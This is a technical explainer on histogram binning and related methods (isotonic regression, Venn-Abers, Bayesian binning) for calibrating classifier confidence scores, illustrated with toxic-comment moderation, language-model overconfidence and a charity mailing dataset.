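# Histogram binning for classifier confidence scores, and its calibration across subgroups

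## Scores, labels and what calibration means

Histogram binning turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. It takes items whose correct category is known, sorts them into ranges by score, and replaces every score in a range with the share of items in that range that belong to the category being predicted. The idea of checking probabilities against frequencies comes from weather forecasting. Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, dates it to 1950 and applies it to spam filters, where 70% of the messages given a 70% chance of being spam should be spam.

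A binary classifier sorts items into those that belong to a category and those that do not. For example, a classifier that looks for toxic comments on a news site gives each comment a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the comment is more likely to be toxic. The label is the reference answer, which is 1 if the comment is toxic and 0 if it is not. The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit has run since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). It remains in service until December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

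A site that only wants to hide the worst comments can pick a threshold by trial and error, without knowing what the scores mean. Estimating how many of 10,000 comments are toxic, or weighing one kind of mistake against another, requires real probabilities. For example, if wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the site should remove only comments whose chance of being toxic is above 4/(4+1), or 80%. A score threshold of 0.8 applies this rule correctly only if 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic.

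Finding out what a score of 0.8 means requires labelled items that the classifier did not see in training, called the calibration set. The training items are unsuitable because the classifier was fitted to their labels, so its scores look better on them than they will on new items.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

Researchers have read Perspective's scores in incompatible ways. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats the score as a probability of toxicity because the model had gone through isotonic regression, a calibration method that fits a rising curve to labelled data. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, citing Jigsaw's own documentation, which describes normalising them against a set that is half toxic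 and half not.

Accounting for prevalence resolves part of this disagreement. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items in a population whose label is 1. A score can match frequencies on a set where half the comments are toxic and still be badly off on any real comment section. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct on the balanced set, so that nine comments with that score are toxic for every one that is not. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, there is one toxic comment for every nineteen others. If the toxic and harmless comments there each resemble their counterparts in the balanced set, the odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 19, which is a 32% chance of being toxic. A comment on this site needs a score of 0.95 to have an even chance of being toxic.

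Most classifiers learn by minimising a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this training does not guarantee scores that can be read as probabilities. The scores are miscalibrated if some simple adjustment to them after training could still lower the loss on new data.

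Their counterexample uses a single feature x. Items with label 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1, items with label 1 are spread evenly from −1 to 3, and there are equally many of each. Between −1 and 1, where the two groups overlap, the true chance of label 1 is one half. Logistic regression, a standard method that minimises a proper loss, can only fit a smooth rising curve here, so its scores climb through the overlap while the true chance stays flat. Older image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated for a different reason. They fitted small training sets almost perfectly, and a low training loss implied little about the loss on new images.

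Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this classifying, and they can be overconfident. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute this to the later stages of training. A language model first learns to predict text, which pulls its probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, and an answer with even a slight edge keeps gaining probability until the model is nearly certain of it. They took Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on labelled examples with the earlier text-prediction objective. Its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency) fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The extra training covered the same seven tasks as the test, so this result is close to a best case.

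Overconfidence probably depends on the specific algorithm rather than on reinforcement learning as such. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO, a popular algorithm, produced overconfident probabilities, while PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated ones. Removing a single normalisation step from GRPO fixed its overconfidence. Xie and colleagues also blame PPO, but their argument against it is theoretical, and their experiments used GRPO and a preference-training method.

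Two common ways to get a score from a language model are to read the probability it assigns to the word "toxic" as its next output and to ask it to write down a confidence. The second is often the only option when the model is available only through a company's interface. Written confidences are coarse. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for probabilities across 11 datasets and got between 16 and 23 distinct values from each, mostly ending in 0 or 5. The internal probabilities of one of those models took 41,671 distinct values. A written confidence may also have little to do with what the model has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states.

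These confidences usually refer to the model's own answer. A model that answers "not toxic" with confidence 0.9 has in effect given the comment a toxicity score of 0.1.

For moderation, the most direct measurement of calibration comes from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks; half of the items were harmful. All six models were overconfident, with an ECE between about 0.13 and 0.37 when confidence was read from their internal probabilities. Written confidences, though coarse, were better calibrated for every model. These are small models of an older generation, and newer ones vary. In the top band of stated confidence in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had a stated confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable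 5 was close to calibrated on questions where the evidence was not buried.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every score does not reliably correct overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models averaged 88% stated confidence but 79% accuracy. The gap was largest on hard questions and reversed on easy ones, where accuracy exceeded confidence. Subtracting nine points everywhere would therefore worsen calibration on the easy questions. The size and direction of the error depend on the data, and measuring them requires labels.

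### What calibration requires, and what it leaves out

Write X for a comment, Y for its label and h(X) for the prediction. The prediction is calibrated if

E[Y | h(X)] = h(X).

The left side is the average label among all comments that receive the same prediction. Since labels are 0 or 1, that average is the share of those comments with label 1. So 30% of the comments that receive a prediction of 0.3 should be toxic, and the same must hold for every other value that h takes.

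Calibration is a weak requirement. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe it as a minimal consistency condition and contrast it with the ideal, where h(x) equals the chance of label 1 for each individual text x. Nobody can learn the ideal from data, because that would take observing every possible text, and a given text may have a fixed label rather than a chance of one. Calibration only requires that, among all texts with the same prediction, the average label equals that prediction. Predictions can therefore be too high for one kind of comment and too low for another and still be calibrated, which is how the problems with demographic groups arise.

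Calibration is a weak requirement because a useless classifier can meet it perfectly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier gives every comment a score of 0.1 without reading it. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 10% of the comments that received 0.1 are toxic. But its scores don't help a moderator who has time to read 200 comments choose which 200 to read.

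Another classifier gives 0.02 to 800 of the comments and 0.42 to the other 200. It is also calibrated, because 16 of the 800 and 84 of the 200 are toxic. If the moderator reads the 200, they find 84 of the 100 toxic comments. The two classifiers differ in sharpness, which is how far calibrated probabilities spread out from the overall average and is zero for the constant prediction.

Squared error, also known as the Brier score, reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between prediction and label, and it equals the calibration error plus the variation in labels that remains among items with the same prediction. Both predictors here have a calibration error of zero, so the difference between the constant one's score of 0.09 and the sharper one's 0.064 is due entirely to sharpness. A predictor can therefore have a lower squared error than another and still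 be worse calibrated, if it is sharp enough to make up for it.

### Accuracy and ranking are separate matters

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading language models in *ConfidenceBench* and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Among the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B would be chosen as a moderator on expected calibration error (ECE) alone, because its ECE was the lowest, but it let through 54% of the harmful content.

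Ranking is the ability to score items with label 1 above items with label 0. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item with label 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen item with label 0. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though calibrated scores would no longer be calibrated.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of very poorly calibrated confidence scores. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, state its chance of resolving each one, and then try. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 0.617, but it resolved only 9, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have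 scored by saying 0.5 every time. Saying 0.103 every time would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance.

The stated chances had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 0.75 or more, 4 were solved, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is rough because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a proof strategy, but the stated chances were clearly overconfident.

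Calibration, unlike ranking, can be repaired after a classifier is trained. Hu did this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. For the worst model that number was 9, which lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.62. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing the order of the items or any decision.

### Two uses of bins

A bin is a range of scores treated as one, and bins have two different uses. Flach shows why they are needed with an example of eight rain forecasts. The forecaster says 0.1 twice, 0.4 twice, 0.7 three times and 0.9 once. It rains on neither of the 0.1 days, one of the 0.4 days, two of the 0.7 days and the single 0.9 day. The forecasts look decent, though eight days is a small sample. If we change them slightly so that all eight differ, each forecast has only one outcome, and every observed frequency is 0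 or 1. We then have to pool neighbouring forecasts to get frequencies worth comparing with them, and the result depends on how we pool.

One can check calibration by grouping predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of its items whose label is 1. Histogram binning instead uses bins to correct scores. It replaces each original score with the bin rate, which is the share of calibration items in the bin whose label is 1.

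Fitting the correction and checking its calibration require separate labelled items. If both use the same items and the same bins, the corrected prediction in each bin equals the frequency it is checked against, so the measured error is zero whether or not the correction is good.

### Labels are fallible too

The discussion so far assumes that labels are correct, which is doubtful for toxic comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Written instructions do not settle what counts as toxic either. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's raters could apply the label when either condition held.

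Whether a score is calibrated depends on how the label is defined. Suppose that 70% of readers would call each comment in some bin toxic. The bin rate is about 0.7 if the label comes from one randomly chosen reader, and about 1 if it comes from the majority of a large panel. Each rate is correct for its own definition of the label.

Stronger language models increasingly supply or audit labels. Hu had two of them relabel 150 benchmark items, and their agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87. Since half the items were harmful, each model disagreed with the existing labels on roughly 6 items in 100. This agreement is high by the standards of the field, but the remaining disagreement is enough to matter when trying to detect a calibration error of only a few points.

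Random labelling mistakes make the bin rates less precise. A consistent bias is worse, because more labels from the same labellers won't reveal it. If the labellers miss one toxic comment in five and make no other mistakes, a bin where half the comments are toxic gets a bin rate of 0.4, and a check against fresh labels from the same labellers will give 0.4 again.

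## How binning turns scores into probabilities

Histogram binning needs only the score and the label of each calibration item. It works on any classifier, including one that a site can reach only through a company's interface. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) lists it among three standard tools for someone who inherits a log of confidences and outcomes and has nothing else to go on. The method has four steps:

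1. Sort the calibration items by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins and note the scores where the cuts fall. These are the bin edges.
3. Average the labels in each bin to get its bin rate.
4. Give each new item the bin rate of the bin that its score falls into.

In symbols, if bin b holds N_b calibration items and K_b of them have label 1, then

h(x) = K_b / N_b

for every item x whose score lies in bin b. The first three steps produce a short table, the calibration map. The classifier itself does not change.

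Suppose a news site has 1,000 labelled comments, 300 of them toxic, and cuts them into five bins of 200:

| Score | Comments | Mean raw score | Toxic comments | Bin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 200 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 200 | 0.19 | 16 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 200 | 0.45 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 200 | 0.74 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 and above | 200 | 0.93 | 150 | 0.75 |

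New comments with scores of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.84 all get a probability of 0.45. The raw scores are too high in every bin, but by different amounts, such as 0.02 in the lowest bin and 0.29 in the fourth. Overall they average 0.47, while the prevalence is 0.30. For another 10,000 comments with the same mix of scores, adding up the raw scores would give a prediction of 4,700 toxic comments, compared with 3,000 from adding up the bin rates.

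With a single bin, the map would give every comment 0.30, the calibrated but useless constant prediction from the previous section. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) starts from that case, then cuts the list at the median score so that each half gets its own rate. More bins divide the list further. The paper's version leaves the items that mark the edges out of the averages, which makes it easier to prove that the same set of items can both set the edges and supply the rates. In the comment example, that would drop 4 of the 1,000 comments.

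The map depends only on the number of positives and negatives in each bin. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) writes the bin rate in terms of these counts for data that stay with separate holders. Sites that agreed on the bin edges could build one map by adding their counts, without showing each other any comments.

### The sampling error of a bin rate

A bin rate is an estimate from a sample. In the fourth bin 90 of 200 comments were toxic, and another 200 comments from the same score range would probably have given a slightly different number. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

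√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The range within two standard errors of 0.45 is about 0.38 to 0.52. The raw scores in this bin were too high by 0.29, about eight standard errors, so chance does not explain the gap. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels.

In the lowest bin, 4 of 200 comments are toxic. The standard error is only 0.01, but that is half the estimated rate of 0.02, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.55% to 5%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a decision about one comment, but for a site estimating how many of two million low-scoring comments are toxic, the interval runs from about 11,000 to 100,000.

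The formula assumes that the labels in a bin are independent. Two hundred comments from one heated thread give the site less information than two hundred from different threads. The problem is worse for images. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) bins individual pixels, and neighbouring pixels usually share a label.

### The charity mailing experiment

*Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) introduced histogram binning to correct the scores of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each category. Real features overlap, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence several times, which pushes its scores too close to 0 and 1. It still tends to rank items well.

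The main dataset, KDD'98, came from a data-mining contest and described past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom gave again. A letter cost $0.68, so writing to someone was worthwhile only if their chance of giving, multiplied by their expected gift, exceeded $0.68. For an expected gift of $13.60, the chance had to exceed 5%. Applying this rule requires actual probabilities, because the threshold varies with each person's expected gift.

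Zadrozny and Elkan trained on 95,412 people and tested on another 96,367. They cut the naive Bayes scores into ten bins of equal size, and compared ten methods in all, most of them based on decision trees. They used four measures: squared error, log loss (which punishes confident mistakes heavily), the profit from the mailing, and lift, which is how much more common donors are among the highest-scoring people than overall. Some of the test results were:

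| Method | Squared error | Log loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, raw | 0.1011 | 0.304 | $9,531 |
| Naive Bayes, binned | 0.0953 | 0.284 | $14,642 |
| Prevalence for everyone | 0.0960 | 0.289 | $12,252 |
| Decision tree, raw | 0.1021 | infinite | $10,538 |
| Decision tree, best correction | 0.0953 | 0.284 | $14,741 |

The squared error here counts both categories, so it is twice the Brier score of the previous section. Raw naive Bayes did worse than giving everyone the same 5% probability. Its profit was also lower than the $10,560 that writing to everybody would have made. Binning raised the profit from naive Bayes by more than half. The differences in squared error look small because donors are rare, and Zadrozny and Elkan recommended profit and lift for future comparisons.

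Binning did not improve lift, which depends only on ranking. The binned scores gave the same lift as the raw scores at cut-offs that fell on a bin edge. Everyone in the top tenth had the same binned score, so people within that group could not be ranked by it.

A decision tree already does a kind of binning. It sorts people by a series of questions into groups called leaves, and scores each person by the share of donors in their leaf. These shares were poor probabilities because training picks the questions that make the leaves as pure as possible on the training labels, which pushed the shares towards 0 and 1, and because many leaves held only a few people. The raw tree would have earned $24,212 on the people it was trained on, against $10,538 on new ones. Histogram binning chooses its bins by score, without using the labels, so it avoids both problems if the bins are large.

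Zadrozny and Elkan corrected the trees' scores by smoothing, described below, and by a method they named curtailment, rather than by binning. Curtailment ignores any part of the tree with fewer than 200 people and uses the larger group above it. Combining smoothing and curtailment gave the highest profit.

These results come from one split of one dataset, but results on a second contest dataset support them. There, binning cut the squared error of naive Bayes from 0.134 to 0.107, the lowest of any method. Zadrozny and Elkan binned the same people they had used to train naive Bayes, arguing that this classifier does not need a separate set. Its binned squared error was almost identical on training and test data. Reusing the training data is not safe in general, because a large neural network that fits its training labels almost perfectly would then give bin rates close to 0 and 1.

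### Empty bins and small counts

Bins of equal width can be empty, unlike bins with equal numbers of items. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods covering nearly 2,000 experiments, assigns an empty bin the overall prevalence. In the comment example that would be 0.30, which is tolerable in the middle of the range but not at the top, where a comment with a higher score would get a lower probability of being toxic. Merging the empty bin with its neighbour seems safer.

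Tied scores cause a different problem. If 400 comments all have a score of 0.95, no bin boundary can separate them, so Berta and colleagues merge the affected bins. Such ties are common when language models write out their confidence as coarse values.

A bin can also hold items but no positives. Its bin rate is then 0, which would mean that a toxic comment with such a score is impossible. If one turns up, the log loss is infinite. The standard remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary items to each bin before computing the rate. The Laplace correction adds one positive and one negative:

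(K + 1) / (N + 2)

A bin with no toxic comments out of 20 then gets 1/22, or about 0.045. This pulls every rate towards one half, which Zadrozny and Elkan considered unreasonable when one category is much rarer than the other. They preferred m-estimation, which adds m imaginary items with the overall prevalence p:

(K + m × p) / (N + m)

They suggested choosing m so that m × p is about 10, which gave m = 200 for the charity data. The tree's scores ranged from 0 to 1 before smoothing and from 0.022 to 0.102 after it.

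That much smoothing suits leaves with only a few people in them, but it would distort the comment map. With a prevalence of 0.30, the rule gives m = 33, which raises the lowest bin's rate from 0.02 to 14/233, or 0.06. The smoothing triples the rate even though the bin's 200 labels were already enough to show that it is far below 0.30.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht use a gentler version in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They pull each rate towards the midpoint of the bin's score range and spread only two imaginary items across all the bins. With five bins, each gets 0.4 of an item. The lowest bin rate stays at 0.02, while a bin with no positives among 20 comments gets about 0.001 instead of 0. The raw scores may be a bad guide to the right target, but the target has little effect at this weight.

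Another safeguard is a minimum bin size, which the code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* sets at ten items. This prevents empty bins, but a bin's estimated rate can still be imprecise. For example, a rate of 0.45 estimated from ten items has a standard error of 0.16.

### What binning loses

Every comment in a bin gets the same probability, so binning discards the order of the scores within each bin. In the example, 13% of the pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment share a bin and are therefore tied. If a tie counts as half right, the binned probabilities have an AUROC of 0.85. The raw scores would reach 0.91 if they ranked all the tied pairs correctly.

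The loss matters most near a decision threshold. The site in the previous section wanted to remove comments with more than an 80% chance of being toxic. No bin rate is that high, so the site removes nothing if it uses this map. Suppose the top bin contains 100 comments that score about 0.88, of which 60 are toxic, and 100 that score about 0.98, of which 90 are toxic. The site should remove the second group, but it can't know that from the bin's overall rate of 75%.

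The map also jumps at the bin edges. A comment that scores 0.84 gets a probability of 0.45 and one that scores 0.86 gets 0.75, although their scores are almost the same. Platt scaling avoids these jumps by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, but the true relationship between score and probability may have some other shape.

Whether binning is worth this loss depends on how wrong the raw scores were. In the mixed top bin, the raw scores of 0.88 and 0.98 differ from the true rates of 0.60 and 0.90 by 0.28 and 0.08, for an average squared error of 0.042. The bin rate of 0.75 differs from both true rates by 0.15, for a squared error of 0.023, so binning reduces the error. If the raw scores had been within 0.05 of the true rates, binning would have made the probabilities less accurate.

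Berta and colleagues found both increases and decreases in squared error after binning. On 832 experiments with tabular data, where the raw scores were already fairly good, they compared 19 calibration methods with leaving the scores alone. Binning with ten equal-mass bins ranked first for reducing ECE but last for both squared error and accuracy. It raised squared error by 0.0044 on average, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. On 13 image-recognition experiments, where the raw scores needed much more correction, the same method lowered squared error by 0.026, compared with 0.035 for the best method. Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps are generally better than binned ones, and they warn that computing ECE with bins makes methods that use bins look better than they are. These findings are a serious argument against histogram binning for a site that can fit a smooth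 curve just as easily.

Binning has an advantage when higher scores do not mean a higher chance of label 1, because the bin rates do not have to rise with the score. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which a simple linear classifier ranked items no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Binning its scores raised the AUROC to 0.84. Isotonic regression, which cannot map a higher score to a lower probability, reached 0.65, and Platt scaling stayed at 0.50. With small bins, however, this flexibility is a nuisance, because chance alone can put neighbouring rates in the wrong order.

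### More than two categories

Suppose a model classifies comments as harmless, insulting or threatening, and gives each comment a score for every category. Class-wise binning builds one map per category. In the map for insults, a comment has label 1 if it is an insult and 0 otherwise. Each map uses the whole calibration set.

The three results for a comment need not add up to 1. If they are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.05, they add up to 1.10, and the usual practice is to divide each by that total. The chance of an insult then becomes 0.41, although the share observed in the bin was 0.45. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) tested the effect of this division on four image-recognition networks and two sets of photos, one with 10 categories and one with 100. Class-wise binning without the division had the lowest class-wise calibration error in all eight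 cases, once in a tie, but with the division its error was higher than the uncalibrated network's in five of the eight.

Class-wise binning can also change which category gets the highest probability. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, point out that it often lowers accuracy and uses labels inefficiently when categories are rare. For example, if 1 comment in 100 is a threat and there are ten equal-mass bins, the top bin holds 10% of all comments, so its bin rate for threats cannot exceed 0.10. Even an obvious threat will probably get a higher probability for some other category. In 520 experiments with several categories, Berta and colleagues found that equal-mass binning lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Ties are another problem. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that with isotonic regression,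 which also produces flat steps, dividing by the total breaks ties within one category according to the scores of the others.

Top-label binning avoids these problems by calibrating only the score of the category that the classifier chose, which leaves the choice and the accuracy unchanged. The simplest version uses one map for all predictions, whatever the chosen category, with label 1 if the choice was right. Gupta and Ramdas object that this can mislead everyone who relies on it. In their example, half the patients hear that they have disease 1 with probability 0.6, and the other half hear the same about disease 2. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the people told they have disease 1 and for everyone told they have disease 2. Average accuracy is 60%, which matches the stated probability, but 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. A real network showed a milder form of this problem. Among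 photos with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched confidence, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted category and about 90% for another.

Their solution is to fit a separate map for each predicted category, which leaves few labels for each map. With 5,000 calibration photos and 100 categories, each map has about 50 photos, or about three per bin with 15 bins. On that dataset, the separate maps increased the top-label calibration error of all four networks, in one case from 0.118 to 0.143. With 10 categories, they reduced the error for all four.

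Gupta and Ramdas therefore recommend fixing the number of items per bin and letting the number of bins vary. They tested this on a land-cover dataset with seven categories and 40,671 calibration items, using 100 items per bin. The classifier had predicted the rarest category for only 183 of those items, so that category got a single bin. Its calibration error was close to that of the most common category. When they gave every category 50 bins instead, the error fell for the common categories and rose for the rare ones.

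## Where the bin edges go

Most binning methods fix the edges in one of two ways. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of calibration items, like the five bins of 200 comments in the previous section. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The difference matters most when most scores fall in a small part of the range, as they normally do for a classifier that looks for something rare.

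### Equal widths and equal numbers

Suppose a site has 1,000 labelled comments, 50 of them toxic, and most of the scores are below 0.1. Ten equal-width bins give this map:

| Score | Comments | Toxic | Bin rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 720 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 120 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 55 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 32 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
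| 0.4 to 0.5 | 22 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The high-scoring bins are unreliable because they have few labels. The five bins above 0.5 contain 51 comments in total. In the top bin, an exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.36 to nearly 1.

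Ten equal-mass bins of the same comments look very different:

| Score | Comments | Toxic | Bin rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.09 (seven bins) | 100 each | 9 in all | 0.01 on average | 0.01 |
| 0.09 to 0.16 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 to 0.31 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 and above | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Every bin now has 100 labels, but the top bin mixes very different comments. About one in eight comments at its lower end is toxic, compared with five in six at its upper end, and the map gives all of them a probability of 0.30. More labels would solve the equal-width map's problem, but here they would only make the 0.30 more precise, and it would still be too low for a comment that scores 0.95.

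If the site wants to remove comments that are more likely toxic than not, it would remove none using the equal-mass map, but using the equal-width map it would remove the 14 comments that score 0.8 or more, 10 of which are toxic.

A compromise is to start with narrow bins and merge neighbours until each bin has enough items and enough positives. Suppose the site requires at least 20 comments in each bin, including at least 8 toxic ones, and merges from the top down. The resulting edges are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the bins' toxic rates are 0.01, 0.06, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.61. The top bin now has 23 comments, and the standard error of its rate is 0.10.

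Each bin needs a minimum number of positives because, when positives are rare, the relative error of the bin's rate is roughly one over the square root of their number. With 8 toxic comments, the error is about 35%, however many harmless comments are in the bin. In a bin where most comments are toxic, the harmless ones are scarce, so the bin also needs a minimum number of harmless comments.

This rule uses the labels to place the edges, which causes a small bias. A bin closes as soon as it has enough toxic comments, so a chance run of them closes it early and its estimated rate tends to be too high. The site can avoid this by setting the edges with half of the labels and computing the rates from the other half, but the rates are then noisier. Equal-width and equal-mass edges do not have this problem because they do not use the labels.

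### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression also uses the labels to place the edges. It assumes that the chance of label 1 never falls as the score rises. Each calibration item starts in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher rate of label 1 than the next bin up, the two merge, and this repeats until no such pair remains.

Suppose eight comments, ordered from lowest to highest score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means toxic. The third comment is toxic and the fourth is not, so they merge into a bin with a rate of 1/2. The sixth and seventh merge for the same reason. Their rate of 1/2 is below the fifth comment's rate of 1, so the fifth joins them and the rate becomes 2/3. The final rates are 0 for the first two comments, 1/2 for the next two, 2/3 for the next three and 1 for the last. No other non-decreasing map has a lower squared error on these eight comments.

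*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls isotonic regression a strict generalisation of histogram binning because it chooses the edges and the rates together. That claim is true only when the bin rates rise with the score, which they did not in the artificial dataset described earlier.

Isotonic regression overfits at the ends of the range. If the highest-scoring comment in the calibration set is toxic, the top bin gets a rate of 1, even if it contains only that comment. Likewise, the bottom bin gets a rate of 0 if the lowest-scoring comment is harmless. In Berta and colleagues' 832 tabular experiments, isotonic regression lowered squared error by 0.0023 on average but raised log loss by 0.16.

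Venn-Abers prediction reduces this problem by fitting the isotonic map twice for each new comment, once as if the comment were harmless and once as if it were toxic. The two fits give the new comment probabilities p₀ and p₁, which combine into

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose a ninth comment scores higher than the other eight. Ordinary isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1. In Venn-Abers, adding the comment with a toxic label gives p₁ = 1. Adding it with a harmless label puts the top five comments in one bin with a toxic rate of 3/5, so p₀ = 0.6. The combined probability is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Venn-Abers lowered log loss by 0.016 in the same 832 experiments.

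### Averaging over many binnings

Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015, builds many calibration maps, each with a different number of equal-mass bins, and averages their predictions. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single set of edges. With N calibration items, the number of bins ranges from ∛N/10 to 10∛N, or from 1 to 100 for 1,000 comments.

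Each map's weight in the average is proportional to the probability of the observed labels under that map, averaged over all possible values of its bin rates. More bins fit the labels more closely, but they also spread probability over more possible label patterns, so an unnecessary bin lowers the weight.

Suppose 20 comments are sorted by score, and the lower half contains 1 toxic comment and the upper half 7. If every possible bin rate is equally likely beforehand (a simpler assumption than the paper's), the labels are 18 times as probable with two bins as with one, so the two-bin map gets about 95% of the weight. If each half instead contains 4 toxic comments, the single bin is favoured by 2 to 1.

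Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues first tested BBQ on the artificial dataset from the previous section, with 1,000 items for training and calibration and another 1,000 for testing. With the simple linear classifier, ECE was 0.28 before correction, 0.07 after histogram binning and 0.03 after BBQ. They then tested it on 30 real datasets with three kinds of classifier. On ECE, BBQ ranked significantly better than histogram binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. On squared error, it ranked better than histogram binning and Platt scaling but about the same as isotonic regression. These are average ranks, which do not show how large the improvements were.

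A simpler way to avoid fixed edges is to centre a bin on each new score and take the share of positives among the calibration items inside it. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, tried this on the artificial dataset and also got an ECE of 0.03. The bin's width still has to suit the data, because a narrow bin may contain almost no labels where scores are sparse.

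### Tied scores

Equal-mass bins have to merge when scores are tied, and the coarse confidences that language models write out can leave very few bins. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. With ten equal-mass bins, at least five of the nine cuts would fall on 95%. Merging the duplicates would leave at most six bins, one of which would hold more than half of the data.

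Larger models also report a few confidence values most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three question sets. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up at least 78% of its scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

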